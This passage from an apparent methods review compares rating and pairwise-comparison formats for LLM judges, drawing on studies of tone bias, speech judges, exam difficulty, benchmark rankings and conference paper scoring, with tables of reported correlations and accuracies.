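In Hsee's examples, the second item made a relevant feature easier to judge. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a second item can also give weight to an irrelevant feature. They had a model rewrite answers to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing their content, and told it to leave any factual errors in place. For example, "There were 15 people who got on the bus" became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus".

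The first test used pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Four open models judged each pair both by comparing the two answers and by rating each one. The researchers then rewrote the answer that each model had ranked lower. The rewritten answer came out ahead in about 35% of comparisons and 9% of pairs of ratings.

The second test used 400 prompts, each with a question and three instructions about format, such as using bullet points or including certain words. The judges had to assess only how well an answer followed the instructions. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three instructions and then rewrote it in each style, so the two versions should have tied.

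| Judge | MT-Bench: ratings reversed | MT-Bench: comparisons reversed | Equal answers: ratings tied | Equal answers: comparisons tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The comparison prompt offered a tie option, but the judges rarely used it. They tended to choose the rewritten answer, although the prompt asked only about the format instructions.

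The MT-Bench result is harder to interpret. Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites reversed 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9% of comparisons. Three such different styles are unlikely to appeal to the judges equally, so perhaps any rewrite by a capable model would have reversed about a third of the comparisons, for example because it reads more smoothly. The experiment didn't include a neutral paraphrase, which would have tested this. Tone may also be a fair criterion on MT-Bench, where the judge assesses general quality. Tripathi and colleagues point out that they measured how far the verdicts moved, not whether the verdicts became less accurate.

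### Resistance or an insensitive scale

The low reversal rate for ratings could arise because the scale is too coarse to show the effect of tone, even if tone affects the judge equally in both formats. Suppose a judge's underlying scores for two answers are 6.1 and 5.7 on the 7-point scale, and an assertive rewrite raises the second to 6.3. In a direct comparison, the preference reverses. If the judge can give only whole numbers, both answers get a 6 before and after the rewrite, so the ratings don't change.

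The high tie rates make this plausible. Tripathi and colleagues describe their ratings as expected scores, which are almost never equal, so they must have rounded the scores or used the most likely rating when counting ties. A tie was the correct result for answers that followed the instructions equally well, but a judge that gave every answer a 6 would also have tied them all.

The rewrites weren't always equal in quality. In the paper's example, one instruction forbids the words "yes" and "no", but the assertive version uses "no" twice. A judge that rated both versions the same would have missed this violation.

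Another experiment varied the answers' true quality as well as their tone. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or all three. The researchers made only the worse answers more assertive, then measured how often the two larger judges ranked the correct answer higher.

Without the assertive rewrites, the judge usually identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the other answer broke two or three instructions. With the rewrites, comparisons became much less accurate when the worse answer broke one or two instructions, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before. A judge that gave every answer a 6 could not have ranked the better answer higher, so the ratings must have reflected broken instructions and been largely unaffected by tone. An insensitive scale therefore can't explain the whole difference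 between the formats.

The test covers only clear faults, though. A missing keyword or a paragraph without bullet points could easily lower a rating by a full point, while two ordinary answers may differ by much less. Landesberg found that GPT-5 usually picked the better of two ordinary answers it had rated equally, so ratings do miss real differences of that size. The test also used only one style of rewrite.

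Tripathi and colleagues also ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by Elo score twice, once from comparisons and once from ratings. Making the three lowest-ranked chatbots' answers more assertive moved those chatbots up considerably in the comparison-based ranking, but much less in the ratings-based one. A developer could climb a leaderboard this way without improving the model.

On these ordinary answers, the ratings produced a ranking that was steadier under the rewrites but didn't separate strong chatbots from weak ones very well. Its three lowest chatbots were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so it must have placed GPT-4 below Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model. The ranking based on comparisons more plausibly had GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B as its bottom three.

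### Analyzing each answer alone before comparing

Jeong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2024 with older judge models. They used 319 trick pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction, and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. Ratings were more accurate than comparisons on the trick pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones.

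In a third method, called PREPAIR, the judge first analyzes each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other. It then sees both answers with both analyses and chooses between them.

| Judge | Trick pairs: ratings | Trick pairs: comparisons | Trick pairs: PREPAIR | MT-Bench: ratings | MT-Bench: comparisons | MT-Bench: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
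| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

(The paper gives two different figures for Llama 3.1 8B's comparisons on the trick pairs, 48.6% and 61.4%, so the table leaves that model out.)

Rating answers instead of comparing them kept GPT-3.5 from being misled by the attractive answer in trick pairs, but it still couldn't reliably identify the better one. Its comparisons were right on only 36% of these pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while its ratings were right on 52%. GPT-4o-mini's ratings did identify the better answer, 78% of the time.

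The reversal between the two test sets may partly come from how Jeong and colleagues read the ratings. They used expected scores on the trick pairs but whole-number ratings on MT-Bench, where ties would have made the ratings less accurate. For GPT-4o, comparisons beat ratings by 17 points in their MT-Bench test, but by about 5 points or less in Wang, Zhang and Choi's test of the same model.

To see why the comparisons failed, Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong choice, and 64 of them described the worse answer's faults correctly. In those cases the judge had noticed the faults but given them too little weight, as a shift in weights predicts. However, an explanation may not reflect how the judge decided.

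Another version of the method gives better evidence that seeing the second answer causes the errors. It asks the judge for the same separate analyses but shows it both answers from the start. With GPT-3.5, this version was right on 37.6% of trick pairs, compared with 54.2% when the judge analyzed each answer alone. The figures were 68.7% and 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini, and 78.4% and 80.9% for GPT-4. Both versions end with a choice between the two answers, so the higher accuracy when answers are analyzed alone must come from not showing the judge the other answer during the analysis.

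With GPT-4o, the two versions were equally accurate, and PREPAIR got only one more trick pair right than an ordinary comparison. The 24% improvement that Jeong and colleagues report is a relative gain averaged over six models, and it comes mostly from the weaker ones. PREPAIR also made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 about 3 points less accurate on the ordinary pairs. It adds one call per item, though a program can reuse that item's analysis in all its comparisons.

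The strongest judge in that test was therefore the least affected. But trick pairs can't show how often a judge goes wrong in normal use, because the attractive answer in them is always the worse one by design. Among ordinary answers, a fuller or more confident one may well be better, so a judge that gives those features some weight will often be right.

### Louder and richer speech

Later work on speech found the same pattern with newer judges. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* tested six models that judge the quality of recordings, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study changed one feature of a recording at a time and had the judges rate recordings alone or compare them in pairs, depending on what each judge could do.

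Raising the volume by 6 decibels doesn't change the speech itself, but all five judges that could make comparisons preferred the louder version, at rates from 54% to 62% with ties counted as half. The effect on ratings was less consistent. One judge rated the louder version slightly higher, but the differences for the two Gemini models weren't statistically significant.

In pairwise comparisons, the judges also chose more detailed sentences over simplified versions with the same meaning 71% of the time, while human listeners did so 55% of the time. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the judges chose recordings lengthened only by silence or repetition over the short originals 41% and 46% of the time, respectively. The ratings showed no consistent preference for more detail.

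The speaker's emotion significantly affected the ratings from four of the five judges that gave them, often lowering the score for sad speech. This is evidence against the explanation that ratings look unbiased only because they barely respond to anything. Human listeners also tended to prefer neutral recordings, choosing sad ones over them only 22% of the time. The judges showed a weaker preference when comparing recordings, choosing the sad version 40% of the time, so comparison doesn't make judges give every feature more weight than people do.

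Human listeners also preferred the louder version 61% of the time, about as often as the judges did. Whether the judges' preference counts as a bias depends on what they are supposed to measure. Favoring the louder recording is right if the aim is to predict which one people will like, and the ratings failed to capture that preference. If the aim is to find the better speech system, volume shouldn't count, and a program can set all the recordings to the same volume before the judge hears them.

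The judges' explanations didn't show which feature had made the difference. One judge never used words such as "loud" or "quiet" in the explanations that were checked, although volume had changed its choices. The judges mostly wrote about naturalness, clarity and intonation, whatever had changed in the recording. Changing one feature and repeating the judgment in both formats is a more reliable way to find out what a judge is responding to.

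## Which order is closer to ground truth and to human rankings

In most published tests, pairwise comparisons produce an order closer to the reference than ratings do. But the advantage ranges from very large to none, and in some tests ratings come closer. The tests also differ in their items, judges, references and number of calls, so an advantage for either format may have little to do with the format itself.

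### Early results with GPT-3.5

Wettig and colleagues ranked ten documents by writing style, using their collective opinion. GPT-3.5-turbo then rated each document from 1 to 10 and compared all 45 pairs. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.79 for comparisons and 0.61 for ratings. If there were no ties, comparisons matched the human order on about 40 pairs and ratings on about 36, a difference of only four pairs.

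The standard deviations over three runs were 0.01 and 0.06, but all three runs used the same ten documents, so they don't show how the result would change with a different ten. Where they report the result, Wettig and colleagues don't say which form of tau they used or how they treated equal ratings. The comparisons took at least 45 calls, against 10 for the ratings.

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension*, found a larger gap on 658 reading questions. The Spearman correlation with the questions' difficulty was 0.404 for comparisons and 0.183 for ratings. Both figures come from ChatGPT-3.5, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. A system trained on about 100,000 other questions to recognize their level reached 0.387.

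### Exam questions

The medical study was a similar test with newer open models. It used questions from two US licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants, and the reference ranking was based on examinees' performance. Each judge estimated every question's difficulty once, as a percentile from 0 to 100. It also compared each question with about 40 others, in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the verdicts into scores. If swapping the two questions changed the verdict, each got half a win.

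The table shows Spearman correlations for the 466 USMLE and 370 PANCE questions in the training sets. The researchers also recalculated the scores using at most five comparisons per question.

| Judge | USMLE: ratings | USMLE: 5 comparisons | USMLE: 40 comparisons | PANCE: ratings | PANCE: 5 comparisons | PANCE: 40 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.349 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.439 |
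| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.396 | 0.249 | 0.296 | 0.348 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.342 | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.318 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0.213 | 0.246 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.232 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.158 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

With 40 comparisons per question, comparisons beat ratings in 11 of the 12 cases, by an average of 0.085 on the USMLE and 0.037 on the PANCE. With five, the average lead falls to 0.049 on the USMLE and practically disappears on the PANCE. Even five comparisons per question cost five times as much as one rating. (Each comparison takes two calls, but it counts toward two questions.)

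In the rating prompt, the model plays an experienced writer of exam questions, while in the comparison prompt it plays an examinee and has to say where examinees are most likely to fail. Some of the lead could come from the examinee role or the hint about failure rather than from the comparison format.

More comparisons help little when the judge is often wrong. Gemma 3 27B gave the same verdict in both orders on 81% of USMLE pairs, but it was right on only 56% of pairs, counting contradictory verdicts as half right. Its correlation hardly rose between five comparisons and 40.

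Using a stronger model may matter as much as changing the format. On separate test questions, single ratings by Claude Opus 5 correlated with difficulty at 0.443 and 0.488 on the two exams. Formulas that combined Gemma 4's judgments with simple features such as question length reached 0.425 and 0.450 using its comparisons, and 0.357 and 0.424 using its ratings. The test sets had only 201 and 158 questions, so the smaller of these differences could easily be chance. The study didn't have Claude compare questions, so it doesn't show whether comparisons would still have an advantage with a model that strong.

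The study used only the Bradley-Terry model and did not test win counts. It cites Liusie and colleagues (2024), who found Bradley-Terry slightly better than win counts when some pairs were missing.

### Chatbots ranked by benchmark accuracy

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) test win counts directly, using a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They ranked 10 to 27 language models on each of five benchmarks by how often each model answered correctly. A judge without the answer key then compared pairs of answers to the same question and chose the one it was more confident was correct, with no tie option.

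For their baseline, the judge labeled each answer on its own as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which is an absolute judgment but a cruder one than a numerical rating. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between each ranking and the accuracy ranking. The formula leaves out ties, but the accuracy ranking had none because the researchers had removed models whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

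| Judge | Labels | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Phi-4 is the only judge with a large difference between comparisons and labels. For the other four judges, each method did better in ten of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. Many of these differences are tiny. With 12 models, as on MMLU-Pro, putting one more pair in the right order raises tau by 0.03.

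Remeli and Hardt argue that comparisons are safer when the judge is weak. Their evidence comes mainly from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, and its tau was 0.24 with labels and 0.56 with comparisons. o3, which could answer 59.3%, did better with labels (0.96 against 0.82). But Gemma 3 27B was also weak on SimpleQA, and its labels did much better than its comparisons (0.67 against 0.24).

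Phi-4's result on SimpleQA, a tau of −0.48 with labels and 0.16 with comparisons, isn't a fair test of the formats. Phi-4 labeled most replies that amounted to "I don't know" as incorrect, which lowered the ranking of models that gave them. The researchers had removed those replies before the comparisons, so this mistake couldn't affect them. But Phi-4's labels also did worse than its comparisons on the other four benchmarks, with tau between −0.09 and 0.44 for labels and between 0.51 and 0.91 for comparisons.

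A judge can rank models even on questions it can't answer. In about 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, and those pairs alone produced a ranking with a tau of 0.68. One reason is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model keeps repeating itself after giving its final answer. When they added echo to one answer in these pairs, o3 chose that answer less often. It preferred the first answer 65% of the time without added echo, 29% when they added echo to the first answer, and 81% when they added it to the second. Echo had no clear effect when only one answer was correct.

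Models that echo tend to be less accurate, so penalizing echo helps put the models in the right order. Labels don't capture this difference, because two correct answers get the same label even if only one echoes. The advantage may not carry over to ranking answers from a single model, where a tidier answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

The researchers also tried four ways of turning gpt-oss-20b's comparisons into a ranking. The average tau was 0.79 for Bradley-Terry, 0.77 for win rates, 0.77 for TrueSkill (a relative of Elo) and 0.72 for Elo. Bradley-Terry and win rates differed by at most two correctly ordered pairs on any benchmark. The gap was larger for Elo, whose tau on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for Bradley-Terry.

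### Conference submissions

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) found no advantage for pairwise comparisons in judging research papers. The papers were submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and the reference was each paper's average score from human reviewers. The first sample had 232 papers, chosen to cover the range of scores fairly evenly.

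GPT-4o-mini saw only titles and abstracts. It rated each paper once from 1 to 10 and compared 1,160 random pairs, with ties allowed. Each paper appeared in ten comparisons on average. The program used Elo to calculate the order from these comparisons, and the researchers also tried three other methods.

| Method | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each paper alone | 0.422 | 0.351 |
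| Comparisons, Elo | 0.410 | 0.285 |
| Rating five papers in one prompt | 0.388 | 0.279 |
| Rating a paper beside three similar ones with known scores | 0.369 | 0.300 |
| Comparisons, Swiss tournament | 0.080 | 0.057 |

The difference in rho between ratings and Elo is 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.127 to 0.151. The formats could be equally good, but this sample is too small to rule out a fairly large advantage for either.

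The ratings have a clearer lead on tau, probably because of ties. Huang and Zhou don't name the form of tau, but they calculated it with the Python library SciPy, whose tau function defaults to tau-b, which adjusts for ties. GPT-4o-mini used only five different ratings, and 87 papers shared the highest. The reported average implies that nearly all the others got a 7, in which case almost half of all pairs were tied. Tau-a, which doesn't adjust for ties, would then be about 0.25 for the ratings, slightly below the 0.28 or so for Elo, which produces few ties.

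The Swiss tournament paired papers with similar records in each of eight rounds. Its poor result shows that the choice of pairs and the scoring can waste information from the comparisons. Elo scoring may also have worsened the result, as it did in Remeli and Hardt's test. Huang and Zhou acknowledge that Bradley-Terry would have been the stronger method, but they hadn't kept the individual verdicts needed to use it.

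Two other judges did worse. Llama 3.3 70B had almost no correlation with the reviewers in either format (−0.004 for ratings, 0.042 for Elo). gpt-oss-120b reached 0.194 with ratings but only 0.035 with Elo, possibly because many of its comparisons failed. It reasons before it answers, so the 200-token limit on comparison replies may have cut it off before it chose a winner. None of its replies was usable when it rated five papers at once with a 500-token limit. Three quarters of its Elo scores fell within one point of each other, as they would if many comparisons had no winner.

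Huang and Zhou then used GPT-4o-mini on all 11,513 submissions that had scores. The correlation was 0.204 for the average of three ratings and 0.142 for Elo with 25 comparisons per paper. Both are much lower than before, partly because the reviewers' scores were closer together, with 61% of papers between 5 and 7. Disagreement among reviewers limits what any method could achieve, but it doesn't explain most of the shortfall, since a single reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the others.

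More comparisons would probably not have helped much. Going from 15 to 25 per paper raised the correlation only from 0.132 to 0.142. The Elo orders from 15 and 25 comparisons per paper had a correlation of 0.811 with each other, even though the larger set included every comparison from the smaller one.

### The order of papers and the placement of their scores

A conference has to accept or reject papers, so the scores themselves matter as well as the order they produce. Huang and Zhou first used a cutoff of 6 for both the reviewers' scores and the model's. Comparisons seem far better by this test. On the full set, excluding withdrawn papers, 61.4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6 were also rejected using Elo scores, compared with 0.5% using ratings.

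But subtracting two points from every rating would change these decisions without changing the order of the papers. To measure the order separately, Huang and Zhou gave each method its own cutoff, chosen to reject as close as possible to 59.5% of papers, the true share below 6. This raised the cutoff for the ratings to 7.67. The table includes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

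| Measure | Ratings, cutoff 6 | Elo, cutoff 6 | Ratings, own cutoff | Elo, own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scored papers rejected | 0.5% | 61.4% | 66.9% | 62.7% |
| Correct decisions | 40.8% | 55.3% | 57.7% | 55.6% |
| Kappa | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.079 |

When each method has its own cutoff, the ratings have the higher kappa, and the confidence interval for the difference (0.006 to 0.058) excludes zero. The comparisons' advantage at a cutoff of 6 therefore came from where the scores fell on the scale. They fell there partly because the program stretched the Elo scores to run from exactly 1 to exactly 10, which put many papers below 6 whatever their quality.

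This test requires knowing the true rejection rate, which a conference using the model would have to estimate. Neither format was accurate enough to use for acceptance decisions, because rejecting every paper would have been right 59.5% of the time.

### Pairs of written answers

The results favor comparisons more clearly on chatbot answers and summaries. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,385 pairs with known human preferences from five datasets. The judges compared each pair in both orders. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher rating won. The table shows the average accuracy of 11 open models with basic prompts.

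| Dataset | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| MT-Bench | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| InstruSum | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| HREF | 67.2% | 72.0% |
| Average | 67.8% | 72.3% |

Ratings won only on LLMBar-Adversarial, the trick pairs on which Jeong and colleagues had found the same reversal.

The judges did better when the prompt included a good example answer written by GPT-4o and instructions for using it. Average accuracy rose to 73.6% for ratings and 79.1% for comparisons, so comparisons stayed ahead. On the adversarial pairs, comparisons were now more accurate, at 74.9% against 71.7% for ratings. A good example may help the judge detect that the attractive answer doesn't do what the user asked.

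Shi and colleagues don't specify how they counted equal ratings. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, judges using a 5-point scale tied on about half of all pairs. If ties were nearly as common in Shi and colleagues' test, they can't all have counted as errors, because accuracy could not then have reached 68%. If each tie got half credit, much of the gap could come from ties that an expected score would have broken.

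### Equal numbers of calls

For separate pairs like these, both formats take two calls per pair, either two ratings or two comparisons. For a long list, most studies use many more calls for comparisons than for ratings. Huang and Zhou made 1,160 comparisons, or five calls per paper, so they also had GPT-4o-mini rate each of the 232 papers five times.

| Method | Calls per paper | Spearman's rho |
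|---|---|---|
| One rating | 1 | 0.396 |
| Average of two ratings | 2 | 0.460 |
| Average of three ratings | 3 | 0.460 |
| Average of four ratings | 4 | 0.446 |
| Average of five ratings | 5 | 0.482 |
| Comparisons, Elo | 5 | 0.410 |

At equal cost, ratings lead by 0.07. This is a reasonable argument for repeating ratings before paying for comparisons, though the sample is small and a better method than Elo might have narrowed the gap. Averaging didn't correct where the scores fell on the scale. With a cutoff of 6, kappa stayed at about 0.05 however many ratings were averaged.

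Ratings can also do well with far fewer judgments. Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, had GPT-4o-mini score European companies' reports on their emissions targets. They checked how well the scores identified companies on the "A-List" of CDP, an organization that collects climate disclosures. One method used a single rating from 1 to 5, calculated as an expected score, and the other used a company's win rate over 24 comparisons with randomly chosen companies.

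The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of A-List companies and the share of other companies that score above it. It was 0.46 for the best rating prompt, which included two example reports, and 0.45 for the best comparison prompt. Without examples, ratings reached 0.42. Comparisons did slightly better on a second measure, the overlap between the two groups' scores, and much better on a third. But the third measure gives better results when scores are spread out, and win rates are naturally more spread out than ratings.

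### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the main results. For rho, tied items each get the average of their positions, as is usual. For Remeli and Hardt, "ratings" means labels, and calls are counted per answer.

| Study | Items | Judge | Reference | Measure and ties | Calls per item, ratings / comparisons | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues | 10 documents | GPT-3.5-turbo | Researchers' ranking | Tau, ties not specified | 1 / at least 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
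| Raina and Gales | 658 reading questions | ChatGPT-3.5 | Difficulty | Rho | Not specified | 0.183 | 0.404 |
| *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* | 466 USMLE questions | Gemma 4 31B | Examinees' results | Rho | 1 / 40 | 0.349 | 0.424 |
| Same | 370 PANCE questions | Gemma 4 31B | Examinees' results | Rho | 1 / 40 | 0.411 | 0.439 |
| Remeli and Hardt | 10–27 models | gpt-oss-20b | Benchmark accuracy | Tau, ties left out | 1 / 2–5 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
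| Same | 10–27 models | o3 | Benchmark accuracy | Tau, ties left out | 1 / 2–5 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Huang and Zhou | 232 papers | GPT-4o-mini | Reviewers' scores | Rho | 1 / 5 | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Same | 232 papers | GPT-4o-mini | Reviewers' scores | Rho | 5 / 5 | 0.482 | 0.410 |
| Same | 11,513 papers | GPT-4o-mini | Reviewers' scores | Rho | 3 / 12.5 | 0.204 | 0.142 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1,385 pairs of answers | 11 open models | Human preferences | Accuracy, ties not specified | 1 / 1 | 67.8% | 72.3% |
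| Chuang and colleagues | Company reports | GPT-4o-mini | CDP A-List | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 1 / 24 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Comparisons led on exam questions partly because they used more calls, since their lead shrank with fewer comparisons. A difference in calls can't explain the result of Shi and colleagues, who used equal numbers for both methods, or why ratings did better on the full set of papers with a quarter as many calls.

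The strength of the judge doesn't predict which format does better either. Remeli and Hardt's results suggest that weak judges benefit more from comparisons, and o3 did slightly better with labels. But in the tests by Shi and colleagues, comparisons led by about 7 points with the GPT models and 4.5 points with the weaker open ones. The GPT rating figure, 80.0%, averages GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while the comparison figure, 86.9%, is for GPT-4o alone. The better format can also vary by task for the same judge. gpt-oss-120b did better with comparisons on exam questions, equally well with both formats on benchmark accuracy, and better with ratings on papers, though failed replies may have caused that last result.

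Both formats are less accurate when items are close in quality, but neither is consistently better. Elo lost more accuracy than ratings when Huang and Zhou moved to the full set of papers, where the scores were closer together. But Landesberg found that comparisons could usually pick the better of two answers with equal ratings. One possible reason is that Landesberg's judge compared the tied answers directly, while Huang and Zhou's compared each paper with only 25 of more than 11,000 others.

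Coarse scales are a problem mainly when each item gets a single rating. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, analyzed 480 answers rated by GPT-4.1-nano, which gave 61% of them exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings put 73.6% of pairs in the same order as GPT-5's labels if ties are excluded, but only 64.1% if ties get half credit. Sood concludes that the judge works better as a comparator than as a measuring instrument. But the judge never compared two answers directly, since every pair was built from separate ratings, so this isn't evidence that asking for comparisons would work better. Remeli and Hardt's labels had only three possible values, yet they ranked models well with most judges because each model's score was an average over many answers.

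The reference may favor the format that produced it. Model ratings did at least as well as comparisons against the ICLR scores, which are averages of human ratings. Comparisons did better against the labels used by Shi and colleagues, which are human choices between two answers. Bansal and colleagues' human judges also gave different results in the two formats, so a model with similar habits could agree more with people when it uses the same format they did. References that come from neither format gave mixed results. Comparisons were better at predicting examinees' results, the two formats were about level on benchmark accuracy for most judges, and the models' stated numbers were better on river lengths and similar facts.

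Huang and Zhou's citation data allow a small check, because they provide a second reference for 126 of the papers. On these papers, Elo correlated more strongly than ratings with both citation counts (0.308 against 0.238) and the reviewers' scores (0.353 against 0.293). The method with the higher correlation was therefore the same for both references, but it changed when the set was reduced from all 232 papers to these 126. With differences this small, the choice of papers may matter more than the origin of the reference. A better test would collect both human ratings and human comparisons for the same items, then check whether each of the model's formats agrees best with its human counterpart.
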